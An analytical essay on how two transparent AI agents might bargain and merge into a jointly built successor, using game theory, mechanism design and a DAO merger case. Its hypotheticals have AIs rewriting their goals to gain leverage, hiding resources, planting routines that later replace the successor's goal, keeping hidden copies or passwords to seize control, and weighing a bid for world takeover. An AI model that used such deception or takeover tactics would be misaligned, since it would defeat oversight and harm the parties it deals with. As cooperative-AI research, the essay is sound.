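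Mistakes would also do more harm in a merger. An agent that misreads its opponent in a repeated game can respond in the next round, but an AI that has handed over everything may not get another chance. A has 60 units without a deal and would get 75 if the gains from merging were split equally. If a mistake would leave A with nothing, A should merge only if it is at least 80% sure that it has understood the joint successor's program.

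Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's test programs averaged 76 lines of Python. A and B can keep the joint successor's program easy to read, but if it includes a large neural network, it will have far more places to hide a change in behaviour than the test programs did. The undetectable-deviations theorem doesn't depend on the programs being short.

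## Does transparency remove bargaining?

Dai did not intend secure joint construction to settle the terms of a merger. In 2009, Dai told a reader, "I'm trying to eliminate courts, not bargaining," and added that eliminating bargaining too would be better but might be too ambitious.

A joint successor with checked code can carry out any deal that A and B write into it. In the running example, it would enforce a 60–60 split of the 120 units just as well as a 90–30 split. Letting programs read each other doesn't determine which deal they reach either, because under the folk theorem a huge range of outcomes is stable. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, warn that each player may act on the stable outcome it slightly prefers, and that the resulting combination may be neither stable nor good.

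Merging AIs still have to bargain over how much weight each one's goals get in the joint goal. A machine that enforces their agreement doesn't make them any less inclined to push for more weight for their own goals.

Dai suspected that bargaining is a smaller problem than enforcement, at least among people. Staff in large companies shirk and build private empires because nobody can enforce a deal in which everyone stops. Academics chase publications partly because a promise to reward work on the most important problems would be hard to enforce. A reader replied with cases where the difficulty lies in the terms themselves: children fighting over a toy, couples arguing about the dishes, and war. Even if Dai is right about people, A and B are assumed to have enforcement, so the remaining problem is agreeing on terms.

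### Splitting the gain

John Nash proposed the best-known rule for such cases in 1950. A and B start from the disagreement point of 60 and 30 units, work out how much each would gain from every possible deal, and choose the deal where the two gains multiplied together are largest:

maximise (A's utility − A's utility without a deal) × (B's utility − B's utility without a deal)

If A gets 80 units and B gets 40, their gains are 20 and 10, and the product of the gains is 200. If A gets 75 and B gets 45, both gain 15 and the product is 225, the highest they can reach. With linear utilities, the rule always divides the total gain equally. A and B can then use a lottery over the weights to write the split of 75 and 45 into their successor.

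Nash proved that only this rule meets four conditions. The deal must be Pareto optimal. If the two sides are in identical positions, they must get the same. The result can't depend on the scale of either side's utility function, so A gains nothing by measuring its utility in tenths of a unit. And if a deal they didn't choose becomes impossible, their choice must stay the same.

The last condition is the one people dispute. Suppose B can use only 50 units, because it wants to fill a particular warehouse. This doesn't change the split under Nash's rule, which gave B only 45. In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a different rule, under which each side's gain is proportional to the most it could gain. A could gain at most 30 units and B can now gain at most 20, so they divide the total gain in the ratio 3 to 2, which gives A 78 units and B 42.

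A would presumably favor the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule and B the Nash rule, because each gets more under that rule. Both rules are reasonable, and nothing in either AI's code shows which is correct. If they bargained over which rule to use, they would still be bargaining over the 3 units.

### Buying weapons first

Both rules depend on what A and B would get without a deal, so each AI has a reason to improve its own fallback or damage the other's before the talks begin.

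Suppose A spends 6 units on weapons that would let it seize 10 of B's units if the talks failed. Without a deal, A would get 60 − 6 + 10 = 64 units, and B would get 20. The merger would produce 114 units instead of 120, because 6 have gone on weapons. That is still 30 more than they would have apart, so under Nash's rule each gains 15, leaving A with 79 units and B with 35.

The weapons leave A 4 units better off and B 10 worse off, even though A never uses them. In the lottery, A's chance of winning rises from 62.5% to about 69%. A would have gained the same 4 units from the weapons if no merger had been possible, so the prospect of merging does nothing to discourage A from buying them.

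B can do the same. If B can also spend 6 units to seize 10, and the two arsenals cancel out when both AIs arm, the results are as follows, with A's units first:

| | B doesn't arm | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A doesn't arm** | 75, 45 | 65, 49 |
| **A arms** | 79, 35 | 69, 39 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each AI gains 4 units by arming whatever the other does, and both lose 6 when both arm.

Transparent AIs should be able to avoid arming against each other, since each can submit a program that stays unarmed only if the other's does too. AIs that have already armed could dismantle their weapons in stages. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe this kind of disarmament, in which each side verifiably gives up some options so that the other will give up some of its own. The stages must be scheduled so that neither side would ever do better by stopping, and in some games no such schedule exists.

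But if only A can arm, transparency may help A more than B. A can show B a program that will buy the weapons unless they reach a deal first. The disagreement point is still 64 and 20, but nobody has spent the 6 units yet, so the merger produces the full 120. Each gains 18, which gives A 82 units and B 38. Both do better than if A had actually bought the weapons, but B still gets 7 units less than it would if A couldn't arm.

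### When each side has secrets

So far A and B have known each other's fallbacks. Suppose instead that A would get either 60 or 80 units alone, and only A knows which. B would get 30 alone, the merger produces 120 in either case, and B makes a single final offer.

If B thinks there is a 25% chance that A is strong, B should offer 60 units or slightly more. A weak A accepts, which leaves B with 60, and a strong A refuses. B averages 52.5 units this way, compared with a guaranteed 40 if it offers 80. But when A is strong, the two end up with a total of 110 units instead of 120. A strong A can't prevent this by announcing that it is strong, because a weak A would make the same announcement.

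If A is the only one with a secret, A and B can still merge by letting A make the final offer. A will ask for 90 units whether it is weak or strong, and B will accept 30. This is a bad deal for B, but it wastes nothing.

When both sides have secrets, there may be no such remedy. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved that when a buyer and a seller each privately know what an object is worth to them, in general no set of rules can make every worthwhile trade happen if both are free to walk away, honesty must be in each side's interest, and no outsider pays a subsidy. Suppose both values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Under the best possible rules, they trade only when the object is worth at least 25 more to the buyer than to the seller. They miss 44% of the worthwhile trades, but these are the least valuable ones and account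 for about 16% of the possible gain.

Figueroa (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, mentions corporate mergers among the negotiations in which payments are central, and notes that the theorem applies when the gains from trade are uncertain. Secrets therefore block a merger mainly when its gains might have been small. If everybody knows that A would get at most 70 units alone and B at most 40, they can agree on 75 and 45 without learning anything more, because each would get more than it could alone.

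The theorem also assumes that both sides value money linearly. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that fully efficient trade is possible if the two sides dislike risk enough, or if their private information doesn't affect their utility too much. So two AIs with linear utilities, like A and B, are close to the worst case.

### Who opens their code first?

If B could read A's code and records, A could no longer pretend to be strong. B would offer 80 units to a strong A and 60 to a weak one, and both would accept. Transparency would prevent the failed merger, but B would collect all the gain.

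This gives A a good reason to keep its code closed. Suppose B starts out 75% sure that A is strong. Offering 60 would now bring B only 37.5 units on average, so B offers 80 and keeps 40. A weak A therefore gets 80 units if it keeps its code closed, compared with 60 if it opens it. A strong A gets 80 either way, so it has no reason to open its code. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) analyses situations like this, where a party that reveals its secret would be offered terms no better than walking away. It finds that in some equilibria, just being able to disclose leaves the party with the secret worse off.

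A and B can do better by agreeing on a rule before either inspects the other's code. Under Nash's rule, a strong A gets 85 units if it proves its strength, and a weak A gets 75. A strong A will therefore open its code. B can then treat closed code as a sign of weakness, so a weak A gains nothing by keeping its code closed. Economists call this *unravelling*, and when it works, everyone behaves as if all private information were known.

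Transparency can fail to prevent conflict when an inspection would reveal too much. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example of two countries close to war over territory. Only Country 2 knows whether its army is strong. It could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover which of two places is its weak point. Country 1 wouldn't risk a sneak attack on a guess, since it would lose more by attacking the wrong place than it would gain by attacking the right one, but it would attack if it knew. So a strong Country 2 keeps the inspectors out. If Country 1 thinks Country 2 is probably weak, it offers too little for a strong Country 2 to accept, and they go to war.

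An AI's code probably contains many weak points. If B reads enough of A's code to verify A's fallback, B may also learn A's passwords, unpublished inventions and security flaws. If the merger then falls through, B can use all of this information.

In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, each player submits a program that reveals the player's secrets only to programs that will reveal theirs and carry out the agreed plan. It reveals nothing to other programs and punishes them. In the war example, Country 2 would admit inspectors only from a country whose program can't attack the weak point and will make an offer that reflects Country 2's real strength.

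DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for these programs. Any feasible outcome can be stable if each player expects at least as much from the outcome as it could get while the others punished it and withheld their private information. That includes every efficient outcome meeting the condition, even in settings where Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem rules out efficiency. The results are compatible because Myerson and Satterthwaite's traders can lie about what they know, while players in DiGiovanni and Clifton's model can refuse to disclose information but can't disclose something false.

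The simplest version requires everyone to submit a matching program, like CliqueBot. DiGiovanni and Clifton also built a more robust version from Oesterheld's simulating program. This version sometimes cooperates unconditionally, which makes it slightly exploitable. If it does so 1% of the time, a cheater can gain at most about 2% of the highest payoff in the game.

A more awkward problem is that A's secrets may be in the code B has to read to decide whether to trust A. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the strategy and the secrets in separate modules, or putting copies of both AIs in a sealed box. The copies read each other's full code and report only what their programs have agreed to do and disclose. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents.

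*Agenda*, a proposal for infrastructure that would let people trade with misaligned AIs, has a similar "negotiation box". Each side sends in a delegate it trusts, the delegates negotiate with full information, and only their conclusion comes out. Then somebody destroys the box and wipes the delegates' memories. In one example of a conversation that neither side would want to have outside a box, an AI thinks it has a 20% chance of taking over the world and proposes to settle for 20% of the future. The developers reveal defences the AI hadn't accounted for, its real chance turns out to be 5%, and its share shrinks to match.

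As *Agenda* acknowledges, the conclusion can reveal secrets. If the delegates use Nash's rule and announce 85 units for A, B can work out that A would have had 80 alone. This is harmless if the merger goes ahead immediately. But if the box reports that no deal is possible, B learns that A expects at least 90 units alone while the two are still rivals. A and B also have to trust the box, which they could perhaps build by the same method as the joint successor.

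### Changing goals before the inspection

The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued in 2025 that agents can't simply average their utility functions, because in general the only way to learn another agent's utilities is to ask, and the agent can lie. Ngo expects that agents that can't guarantee each other's honesty will choose a procedure that rewards it. The standard example is cake-cutting, where one person cuts and the other chooses.

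This is too strong as a general claim, because an AI's code, training records and past choices are all evidence about what it wants. The alternative also still involves bargaining. If A cuts the 120 units into two piles and B chooses one, A will make the piles equal and get 60, which is what it had alone. A would therefore insist on another procedure, and the two would have to bargain over which one to use. Ngo accepts this but thinks bargaining over procedures is still more practical than bargaining over every situation that might come up.

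Dai replied that secure joint construction would deal with the lying, since B can see the new machine's goal. Ngo answered that A may benefit from making its lie true, which is much harder to dismiss. For example, A could falsely claim that it gets very angry if it doesn't get enough cake, then rewrite itself so that the claim becomes true and let B inspect the result.

The trick works in the running example. Before the talks, A rewrites its utility function so that staying independent is worth an extra 20 units. This raises its fallback from 60 to 80 and cuts the merger's gain from 30 to 10, so Nash's rule gives A 85 units and B 35. A's code is completely open, and A hasn't lied. Measured by its original goal, A gains 10 units from the rewrite, and if the talks fail it still produces 60.

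B can do the same. If each AI values its independence at an extra 20 units, they need a total of 80 + 50 = 130 units to be satisfied, but the merger produces only 120. They stay apart and, by their original goals, forgo 30 units.

Dai suggested basing the merger on each AI's real utility function, which the other could reconstruct from records of how its makers trained it, and which a superintelligent AI could probably guess well anyway. Ngo doubted this, because an AI that is better at detecting deception would face one that is also better at deceiving. Looking at how one AI behaved when it was less capable wouldn't settle the matter either, since the other couldn't easily tell whether it had sincerely changed or had become better at pretending.

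Another participant thought that AIs might develop a way to show each other their internals on condition that both do so. The participant compared this to the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union knowingly left some of each other's spies in place because a spy could report that an apparent attack was a false alarm. Sharing internals would help prevent concealment. But B couldn't learn why A wants something just by seeing what A wants today, so B would also need A's history, which A controlled until the talks began.

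### Committing first

A can get 85 units without changing its goals. It can install a rule never to accept less and show B the code. B then gets 35 units if it accepts and 30 if it refuses, so it accepts.

But B can install a rule too. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how agents that choose purely by expected consequences can each want to commit as early as possible, and how some can commit too soon, with disastrous results. If A commits to demanding 85 units while B is committing to demand 55, no merger can satisfy both demands, which total 140. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AIs, gives a similar case in which two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource before either can verify what the other has done.

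A could make its demand conditional, dropping it if B has made an incompatible one. But B could read this condition and respond with a high demand of its own, so A may decide that only an unconditional commitment is useful.

Greater transparency could make these races worse. The economics paper *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) found that the advantage of moving first disappears if the other side's view of the first move is even slightly unreliable. Suppose B expects A to demand 75, but its reading of A's code suggests 85. If B knows that it sometimes misreads code, it can attribute the 85 to error and respond as planned, so A gains nothing by demanding more. If B read code perfectly, it could not dismiss the 85 as an error. The result applies to players that don't choose at random, and random choices can restore some of the advantage.

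The ability to predict another AI can even be a handicap. If B predicts what A will do before settling its own policy, B may end up adapting to A's demands, whereas a simpler AI that never thought about B has nothing to adapt to. So each AI has a reason to commit before it thinks about the other, even though that is when it knows least about what it is committing to.

Yudkowsky thinks only foolish agents would get caught in such races, because a sensible agent doesn't reward racing. Suppose two players have $10 to divide, you think $5 each is fair, and the other player demands $6. If you accept with a probability slightly below 5/6, the other player averages slightly less than $5, so they do worse than if they had asked for the fair split, no matter when they made the demand.

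Suppose B thinks a fair split is 75 units for A and 45 for B, which gives A a gain of 15. If A demands 85, a gain of 25, B accepts just under 60% of the time, so A averages just under 75 units. B averages about 33, roughly 2 fewer than the 35 it would get by always giving in. The hope is that A will read B's policy first and not make the demand.

Under this policy, an honest disagreement is fairly unlikely to prevent a merger. In the warehouse example, A might sincerely think the Kalai–Smorodinsky split of 78 and 42 is fair, while B favors the Nash split of 75 and 45. A asks for a gain of 18 and B thinks 15 is fair, so B accepts about five times in six. The risk of losing the merger is much smaller than if each had committed to never budging.

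Dai was not persuaded that this solves the problem, which Dai had worked on intermittently since 2009 without much progress. Dai pointed out that Yudkowsky had described good behaviour in one game without deriving it from a general theory. Yudkowsky agreed, and said he had aimed to identify properties a solution would need. Another participant objected that the aggressive side can reason in the same way as the defender. If A thinks that backing down would reduce its bargaining power in general, it may stick to 85 even against an AI that often refuses. A commitment to resist bullies therefore works only if enough of them take it into account.

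Kokotajlo remains fairly optimistic, since humans are bad at this too and society mostly functions. An AI could also put off thinking about what its rivals might commit to until it has found a bargaining policy with good properties. Another proposal would give every commitment a waiting period, during which its maker could see what others have committed to and withdraw. This seems sensible for A and B, though B would have to trust that A had made no other commitment without a waiting period.

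### Telling bargaining from extortion

Yudkowsky's policy requires B to know which demands are fair, and this is harder when A can harm B. A LessWrong contributor who had worked on merging for years called the difference between bargaining and extortion the hardest part of the whole problem.

A second kind of weapon also costs A 6 units, but it destroys 20 of B's units rather than seizing any. Without a deal, A would get 54 units and B would get 10. The merger would produce 114, a gain of 50. Nash's rule would give each of them 25 of that gain, which would leave A with 79 units and B with 35.

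That is the same split as with the weapons that seize 10 units, because the rule depends only on the disagreement point, not on how A and B reached it. But A would buy those weapons even if B could never concede anything, because seizing 10 units for 6 is profitable. It would buy the other weapons only to frighten B into conceding something.

B could use this difference to ignore any threat that A would have no reason to prepare if B never gave in. B would then calculate its own fallback as 30 units, not 10. If A has already bought the destructive weapons, the gain from merging is 114 − 54 − 30 = 30 units. A gets 69 and B gets 45, so A bears the whole cost of the weapons. Code reading helps B here, because A won't buy the weapons if it can read this policy in advance.

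The test has at least three problems. It doesn't protect B against the first weapons, whose use most people would call robbery. A can also pass it by rewriting itself to enjoy destroying B's property, just as it could rewrite itself to enjoy independence. And the test condemns some ordinary bargaining. When A refuses to merge for less than 85 units, it threatens something that would leave both of them worse off and that it would never do if B were certain not to raise its offer. A shopper who walks out of a carpet shop hoping the owner will run after them is doing much the same.

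### Making failure cheaper

Some researchers have stopped looking for a fair split and want to limit the damage when bargaining fails. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* sets out the Center on Long-Term Risk's plans for this work. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with.

In one version, the agents make the same demands but agree on a less destructive outcome if those demands conflict. Suppose A demands half the influence over a new AI's values, while B demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. Both could keep these demands but agree that, if neither gives way, they will fight for control without the device. They could go further and agree to simulate the war and honour the result.

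Another version uses a *surrogate goal*. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post. Suppose B might threaten to destroy A's factories. To guard against this, A builds a successor with the added goal of preventing the broadcast of some meaningless number, and gives that goal very slightly more weight than keeping the factories. B will then find it easier and a little more effective to threaten a broadcast. If B carries out the threat, it broadcasts the number and leaves the factories intact.

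These methods don't change the terms of the bargain. A successor with a surrogate goal gives in exactly as often as before, and an AI that could extract 79 units still can. But this may make the methods easier to adopt, because A and B don't have to agree on what is fair.

An AI that expects a simulated war may demand more than one that expects a real war, because failure would do less harm, much as people with insurance may take more risks. B should therefore join such a scheme only if A's demands don't depend on whether B joins. The Center's agenda describes a 2024 result by DiGiovanni and colleagues, who found conditions under which each agent would choose to take part and none would end up worse off than if it had given in completely. If A demands 85 units and B demands 55, giving in would leave A with 65 and B with 35. The scheme guarantees them at least these amounts, more than the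 60 and 30 they would get from a failed merger. A isn't rewarding B's stubbornness, since B could have had 35 by accepting A's demand.

The proof assumes that the AIs commit at the same time, that neither expects the other to punish it for taking part, and that each can verify what the other would have done in different circumstances. The third check is even harder to do by reading code than the one a merger needs, because B has to verify how A would have behaved towards an opponent different from B.

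The Center expects advanced AIs to use such schemes by default, but worries that the AIs or their developers will rule the schemes out by accident. For example, a developer might sensibly forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a conflict then left nobody alive to approve a change, the AI couldn't adopt a surrogate goal, even a harmless one. The agenda suggests an exception for this case.

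## Does transparency remove hold-up and defection after the merger?

Suppose A and B have agreed that A gets 75 units and B gets 45. They still have to create a working joint successor, and either could exploit the other during that process or afterwards.

### Preparing for the deal too early

B's factories may need rebuilding to fit the joint successor's plans. If B rebuilds them before the merger, they become less useful to B alone. Suppose they would then make only 18 units if the merger fell through, down from 30. A can now reopen the terms. The gain from merging has grown to 120 − 60 − 18 = 42 units, so Nash's rule gives A 81 units and B 39, which is 6 fewer than B would have received without rebuilding early.

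B can foresee this. Suppose the merger would produce only 110 units with the old factories, and Nash's rule would then give A 70 and B 40. B prefers 40 to 39, so it leaves its factories alone, and each AI ends up with 5 units fewer than it could have had. Although A never makes an unfair demand, the possibility of one wastes 10 units, just as it can stop a supplier from buying specialised machinery.

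The easiest remedy is to leave the rebuilding to the joint successor once it owns everything, so that B never has to face A after rebuilding its factory. Some preparations can't wait, though, because A and B have to design and build the successor while they are still separate. For these, A could run a program that refuses to reopen the terms and let B read it. But A could replace the program the day after B reads it, so B needs to know that A is still running it after the factories have changed.

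### Who hands over first?

The transfer itself is a problem of *fair exchange*, which means swapping two electronic items so that neither side can end up with both. In 1980 Even and Yacobi proved that two parties who distrust each other can't guarantee this just by sending messages. *Fair Exchange*, by Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner, outlines the proof. Any procedure has to end, so some message from B must complete A's access to B's item. B will send that message only if it already has A's item, but then B could stop before sending it and keep both.

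A trusted third party can solve this by collecting both items, checking them and passing them on. Pagnia and colleagues point out that the two sides can trust it only if they know what program it runs, which requires detailed code inspection and secured hardware. The joint successor meets this requirement unusually well, since A and B wrote its program and watched its construction.

In the 2009 discussion of secure joint construction, Dai suggested a clause that makes use of this. A and B write into S, the successor's program, that:

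- if both transfer their resources, the successor pursues the joint goal;
- if only A transfers, the successor acts exactly as A would have acted;
- if only B transfers, it acts exactly as B would have acted.

With this *fallback clause*, the results in units are as follows, with A's first:

| | B transfers | B keeps its resources |
|---|---|---|
| **A transfers** | 75, 45 | 60, 30 |
| **A keeps its resources** | 60, 30 | 60, 30 |

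Neither AI can lose by transferring its resources, whatever the other does, so it no longer matters who goes first. One participant in the discussion suggested handing them over gradually. Another replied that any method that makes each instalment safe would also make a single transfer safe.

Without such a method, instalments can leave some of the resources untransferred. *Gradualism and Irreversibility* (Lockwood and Thomas, 2002) studies two players who can raise their level of cooperation but never lower it, as when two countries destroy weapons that are hard to rebuild. Each increase lowers the payoff of the player who makes it and raises the other's. The only way to punish a cheat is to stop giving more, so the players can't give everything at once, because they would have nothing left to withhold. In one example, full cooperation is a level of 1 and each period counts for 80% as much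 as the one before. The best the players can do is start at 0.4 and rise towards 0.8 without ever reaching it. A and B could get closer to full cooperation if they were more patient, but when payoffs change smoothly, they would always keep back some of their resources.

### What the fallback clause leaves out

The clause requires the successor to act "exactly as A would", so S has to contain A's program, or something close to it. B reads all of S before agreeing. If B then keeps its resources, it faces an opponent whose program it has studied, while A may have learned much less about B. The 60 in the table doesn't account for any advantage this gives B. A could encrypt its part of S, but B would then have to agree to transfer everything it owns to a machine containing a program it can't read.

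Some transfers also can't be undone. If A has taken a factory apart to move it, or had a licence that lapsed when the owner changed, the successor can't do exactly what A would have done. Information is even harder to take back. Pagnia and colleagues note that nobody can stop a recipient who returns digital goods from keeping a private copy, so if B learns A's inventions during a failed transfer, B still knows them afterwards. They advise parties to an exchange to send first whatever the third party can take back. For A and B, that means handing over bank accounts and factories early, and secrets last.

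Delay also causes trouble, even when nobody steals anything. *Failure is (literally) an Option* (Engel, Herlihy and Xue, 2021) describes a way cryptocurrency traders already have to swap coins without a referee. Alice picks a secret number and locks her coins in a program that will release them to Bob if he presents the number before a deadline. Bob locks his coins in a similar program that will release them to Alice for the same number, but with an earlier deadline. When Alice collects Bob's coins, she reveals the number, and Bob uses it to collect hers. If either of them stops before that, the coins go back to their owners.

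But suppose prices change after Alice locks her coins and before Bob locks his. Bob can walk away, and Alice has to wait for the deadline to get her coins back. In effect, Bob has a free *option*, the right to complete the deal only if it still suits him. Engel and colleagues describe a remedy in which Bob first puts down a deposit and loses it to Alice if he backs out. They say 2% is often appropriate, which would be 1.2 units for A's 60. Bob then takes a small risk that Alice will leave after he pays the deposit, but he is probably willing to have 1 coin locked up for a while so that Alice will lock up 100.

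The fallback clause reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If A transfers first, the successor can keep A's factories running while it waits for B. But as long as B may still join on the agreed terms, B can wait to see whether its own factories become more valuable, and join only if they don't. S therefore needs a deadline, and perhaps a deposit.

A and B could save effort by calling on a third party only when something goes wrong. However, Chadha, Mitchell and colleagues proved in *Contract Signing, Optimism, and Advantage* that in any fair and timely contract-signing procedure of this kind, a signer who is willing to hold off calling the third party gives the other signer an advantage. The joint successor avoids this problem by taking part from the start.

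### When nobody is left to make demands

Once both AIs have transferred everything and shut down, hold-up between them is impossible, because neither has anything left to withhold in order to reopen the deal. If the successor owns both a coal mine and a power station, it can build the power station to burn only that mine's coal without worrying that the mine will raise its price.

This protection comes from having one owner with one goal. Transparency only makes it safe to merge. Two AIs that read each other's code but stay separate can still hold each other up whenever something happens that their programs don't cover. Outsiders can also still hold up the successor. If a third AI, C, makes the only spare parts for the power station, C can demand more for them once the station is running.

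### Keeping something back

Whether B has really transferred everything is much harder to establish. Suppose B hides resources that would produce 9 units. The two AIs now contribute resources worth 81 units instead of 90, and since merging raises output by a third, the successor produces 108 units instead of 120. B's share is 37.5%, or 40.5 units. With its hidden 9 units, B ends up with 49.5 instead of 45. A gets 67.5 instead of 75. (With linear utilities these are averages, because the AIs draw lots for the whole output.)

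B gains half a unit for each unit it hides, because its goal keeps the whole unit and gets only half a unit less from the successor. A has less reason to cheat because its goal gets back a larger share of what A contributes. If A hid 9 units, it would gain only 1.5.

To discourage B, A can insist on a penalty in S. If the successor finds hidden resources, B's goal gets only 30 units in total, as if there had been no merger. B then gains nothing on average from hiding 9 units if the chance of discovery, p, satisfies

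(1 − p) × 49.5 + p × 30 = 45

which gives a p of about 23%. The more B hides, the higher the chance of discovery has to be:

| Units B hides | B's total if nobody finds out | A's total | Chance of discovery that removes B's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 46.5 | 72.5 | 9% |
| 9 | 49.5 | 67.5 | 23% |
| 18 | 54 | 60 | 38% |

If B hides 18 units, A gets no more than it had alone. Large stores are easier to find, though, particularly computing sites, which need a lot of power. The required chances therefore seem achievable for factories and power stations, but much less so for a few units' worth of money or software.

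B has shut down by the time the successor imposes the penalty, so the penalty falls only on B's goal. That should still deter an AI that cares only about its goal, whereas a person might not care much about what happens after their death.

A and B have to write the penalty down, because a successor that maximises a weighted sum has no term for punishment. With square-root utilities, it would still make some correction. If it found that B's goal already had 9 units, it would give more of its own 108 to A's goal, leaving A with about 73 units and B with about 44, slightly less than the 45 B would get by being honest. But with no other penalty, the chance of discovery would have to be above about 80% for hiding to leave B worse off on average.

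Severe penalties would make B reluctant to merge at all if they treated an old account that B had honestly forgotten as theft. A also gains when the successor penalises B, so before shutting down A could plant a hidden store that looks like B's. Letting either side declare forgotten property late, without a penalty, would help with honest mistakes but not with planted stores.

### Copies, passwords and changed goals

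The most dangerous things B could keep don't show up in a count of units. A password produces nothing by itself, but it might let a hidden copy of B take over the successor. Suppose a takeover would give B all 120 units, and a failed attempt would leave it with 30. B does better by trying if its chance of success is more than one in six. The successor should therefore change every password and key it inherits, and assume that somebody still knows everything B once knew.

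A copy of B could survive without hidden factories by running on computers rented from outsiders. In an online discussion of merging, a defender proposed designing the process so that any deviation would help the other side. Another participant thought the shutdown was still open to cheating, and said that almost every business deal had involved some cheating, of a new kind each time. The defender answered only that an AI could devise a very secure merging process. The penalty for hidden resources does make cheating help the other side if the successor discovers it, but no rule in S can respond to a copy that the successor never finds.

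A surviving copy wouldn't necessarily attack the successor. It has B's goal, and the successor devotes 37.5% of its output to that goal, so a copy that damaged the successor would lose part of what it wants. The copy might stay quiet and spend its own small resources on B's goal, but it would become dangerous if it got a good chance of taking everything.

The joint successor could also stop pursuing the agreed goal as it rewrites itself. Dai's claim that merging avoids "perpetual agency costs" holds only if a successor that passes the check at the start still has the same goal after many rewrites.

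There is some reason to expect the successor to keep its goal, because it judges each proposed rewrite by the goal it has now, and a version that would pursue something else scores badly. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that artificial general intelligence would make it feasible to perfectly preserve detailed goals far into the future, and to build institutions that pursue them for at least millions of years. But even if this is feasible, it may not be what usually happens. A mistake in one rewrite could change the goal, and the changed successor would then protect the new goal just as carefully.

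A could cause such a change on purpose, for example by hiding a routine in the software it hands over. After a few years, the routine would replace the joint goal with A's own. B watched the successor being built but didn't inspect every program in every factory A owned. The successor would be safer if it wiped the computers it inherits and installed its own software, but this would use up some of the gain from merging.

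A and B could instead leave behind two inspectors, one with A's goals and one with B's, and require both to approve every rewrite. This would catch some mistakes, but it would also bring back hold-up. If the successor needed an urgent repair, A's inspector could refuse to approve it unless A got a larger share.

### Warranties, escrow and earn-outs

Company buyers face the same worries and have contract terms for most of them. In a *warranty*, the seller states that something is true, for example that the company has no undisclosed debts, and agrees to pay if it is false. The penalty for hidden resources is a kind of warranty. The buyer may also put part of the price in *escrow*, where a third party holds the money until the time for claims has passed. S could add an escrow by holding back the last 15 of B's 45 units until the successor has finished searching for hidden property. B's goal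 would lose those 15 units if the search found anything.

Unlike B, a seller usually still exists after the deal, so the buyer can sue if the escrow isn't enough. The seller can also say in advance what it doesn't know, and the two sides can argue afterwards about whether a mistake was honest. S would need rules for all of this, because A and B will no longer exist to give evidence and there will be no judge to hear it.

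An *earn-out* makes part of the price depend on later results, like the extra $250 million that Krafton offered for the Subnautica studio. It helps when the two sides disagree about what the company is worth. However, the buyer usually controls the business after the sale and saves money if its results are poor. Critch and Russell's shifting weights also let later events settle a disagreement, since A gains influence if its forecasts prove better, but no buyer remains who would profit from making the results worse.

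None of these devices covers everything, because real contracts are *incomplete*. Nobody can list every event and say who should do what. When something unexpected happens, the companies renegotiate, or whoever owns the asset decides. The joint successor has a goal instead of a list of duties, so it can work out what to do in situations that A and B never considered. This is probably its biggest advantage over a contract. The fallback clause and the penalty lack this advantage because they depend on definitions that A and B have to write in advance, such as what counts as a complete transfer.

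### The merger of Fei and Rari

Two organisations with public code, Fei Protocol and Rari Capital, merged in 2021. Fei Protocol issued FEI, a cryptocurrency meant to stay worth one dollar, and Rari Capital ran a platform for lending and borrowing cryptocurrencies. Each was a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), in which token holders vote on decisions and programs on a blockchain, a shared public database, carry them out. According to *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs* (2023), people credit Tribe DAO, which governed Fei, with both the first merger and the first wind-down in decentralised finance.

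The law firm Mayer Brown's *Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2022) compares the terms of the merger between Fei and Rari with those of a corporate merger. Fei took over Rari's treasury and its debts, including those from a hack in May 2021. Rari's members could swap each of their tokens for 26.7 TRIBE, Fei's token. Fei's members had three days to cash out if they disliked the deal, but Rari's members had no such right. Some terms were still open after both sides had voted, and Fei's founder said further amendments would follow.

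The code had to handle the order of transfer. Rari Capital's *FIP-51* (2021) lists four steps for Rari's half of the merger, and the last two gave TRIBE holders control of Rari's governance program. Caleb (2021), a Fei contributor, listed the steps for the other half in *FIP-51*, starting with a check that Rari's half had already run. Rari's list has no matching check, so Rari apparently took the risk of going first. Dai's fallback clause would have protected both sides.

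The merger combined the treasuries and the voting, but the two groups of developers stayed separate, as Blockworks' *A Match Made in DeFi* reported at the time.

On 30 April 2022 a thief took about $80 million from Fuse, Rari's lending platform. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2024) said in a later complaint against Rari that the thief had exploited a design flaw in the platform's code. Anybody could have read that code, but the flaw was still there at the time of the theft. A and B could lose everything through a similar flaw in a joint successor. The SEC also alleged that another Rari program, which the company advertised as moving investors' money automatically, often failed until employees started it by hand. Nobody could have learned from the code alone how much the program depended on those employees.

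The members then voted on whether to repay the victims from the shared treasury. About 75% were in favour in the first vote, according to CoinDesk's *Lessons From a DeFi DAO Divorce* (2022), but Fei's leaders later declared it non-binding because it hadn't taken place on the blockchain. A second vote, held on the blockchain, went against full repayment. Blockworks' *Fei Flips Again, Repays Crypto Hack Victims* reports that Fei then proposed to cover less than 10% of the losses of large investors such as Olympus DAO. Fei didn't consider itself liable for the theft, because a separate Rari team still ran Fuse after the merger.

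Fei had about $222 million in assets in August 2022, when its creators proposed to close the DAO, according to Axios' *Another algorithmic stablecoin looks like it is giving up* (2022). After a public outcry and a third vote, the DAO held a fourth vote in September and repaid the victims in full. Olympus DAO, which had lost $9 million itself, cast 93 million of the 99 million votes in favour. Fei's DAO then shut down and divided its remaining assets among the holders of its tokens.

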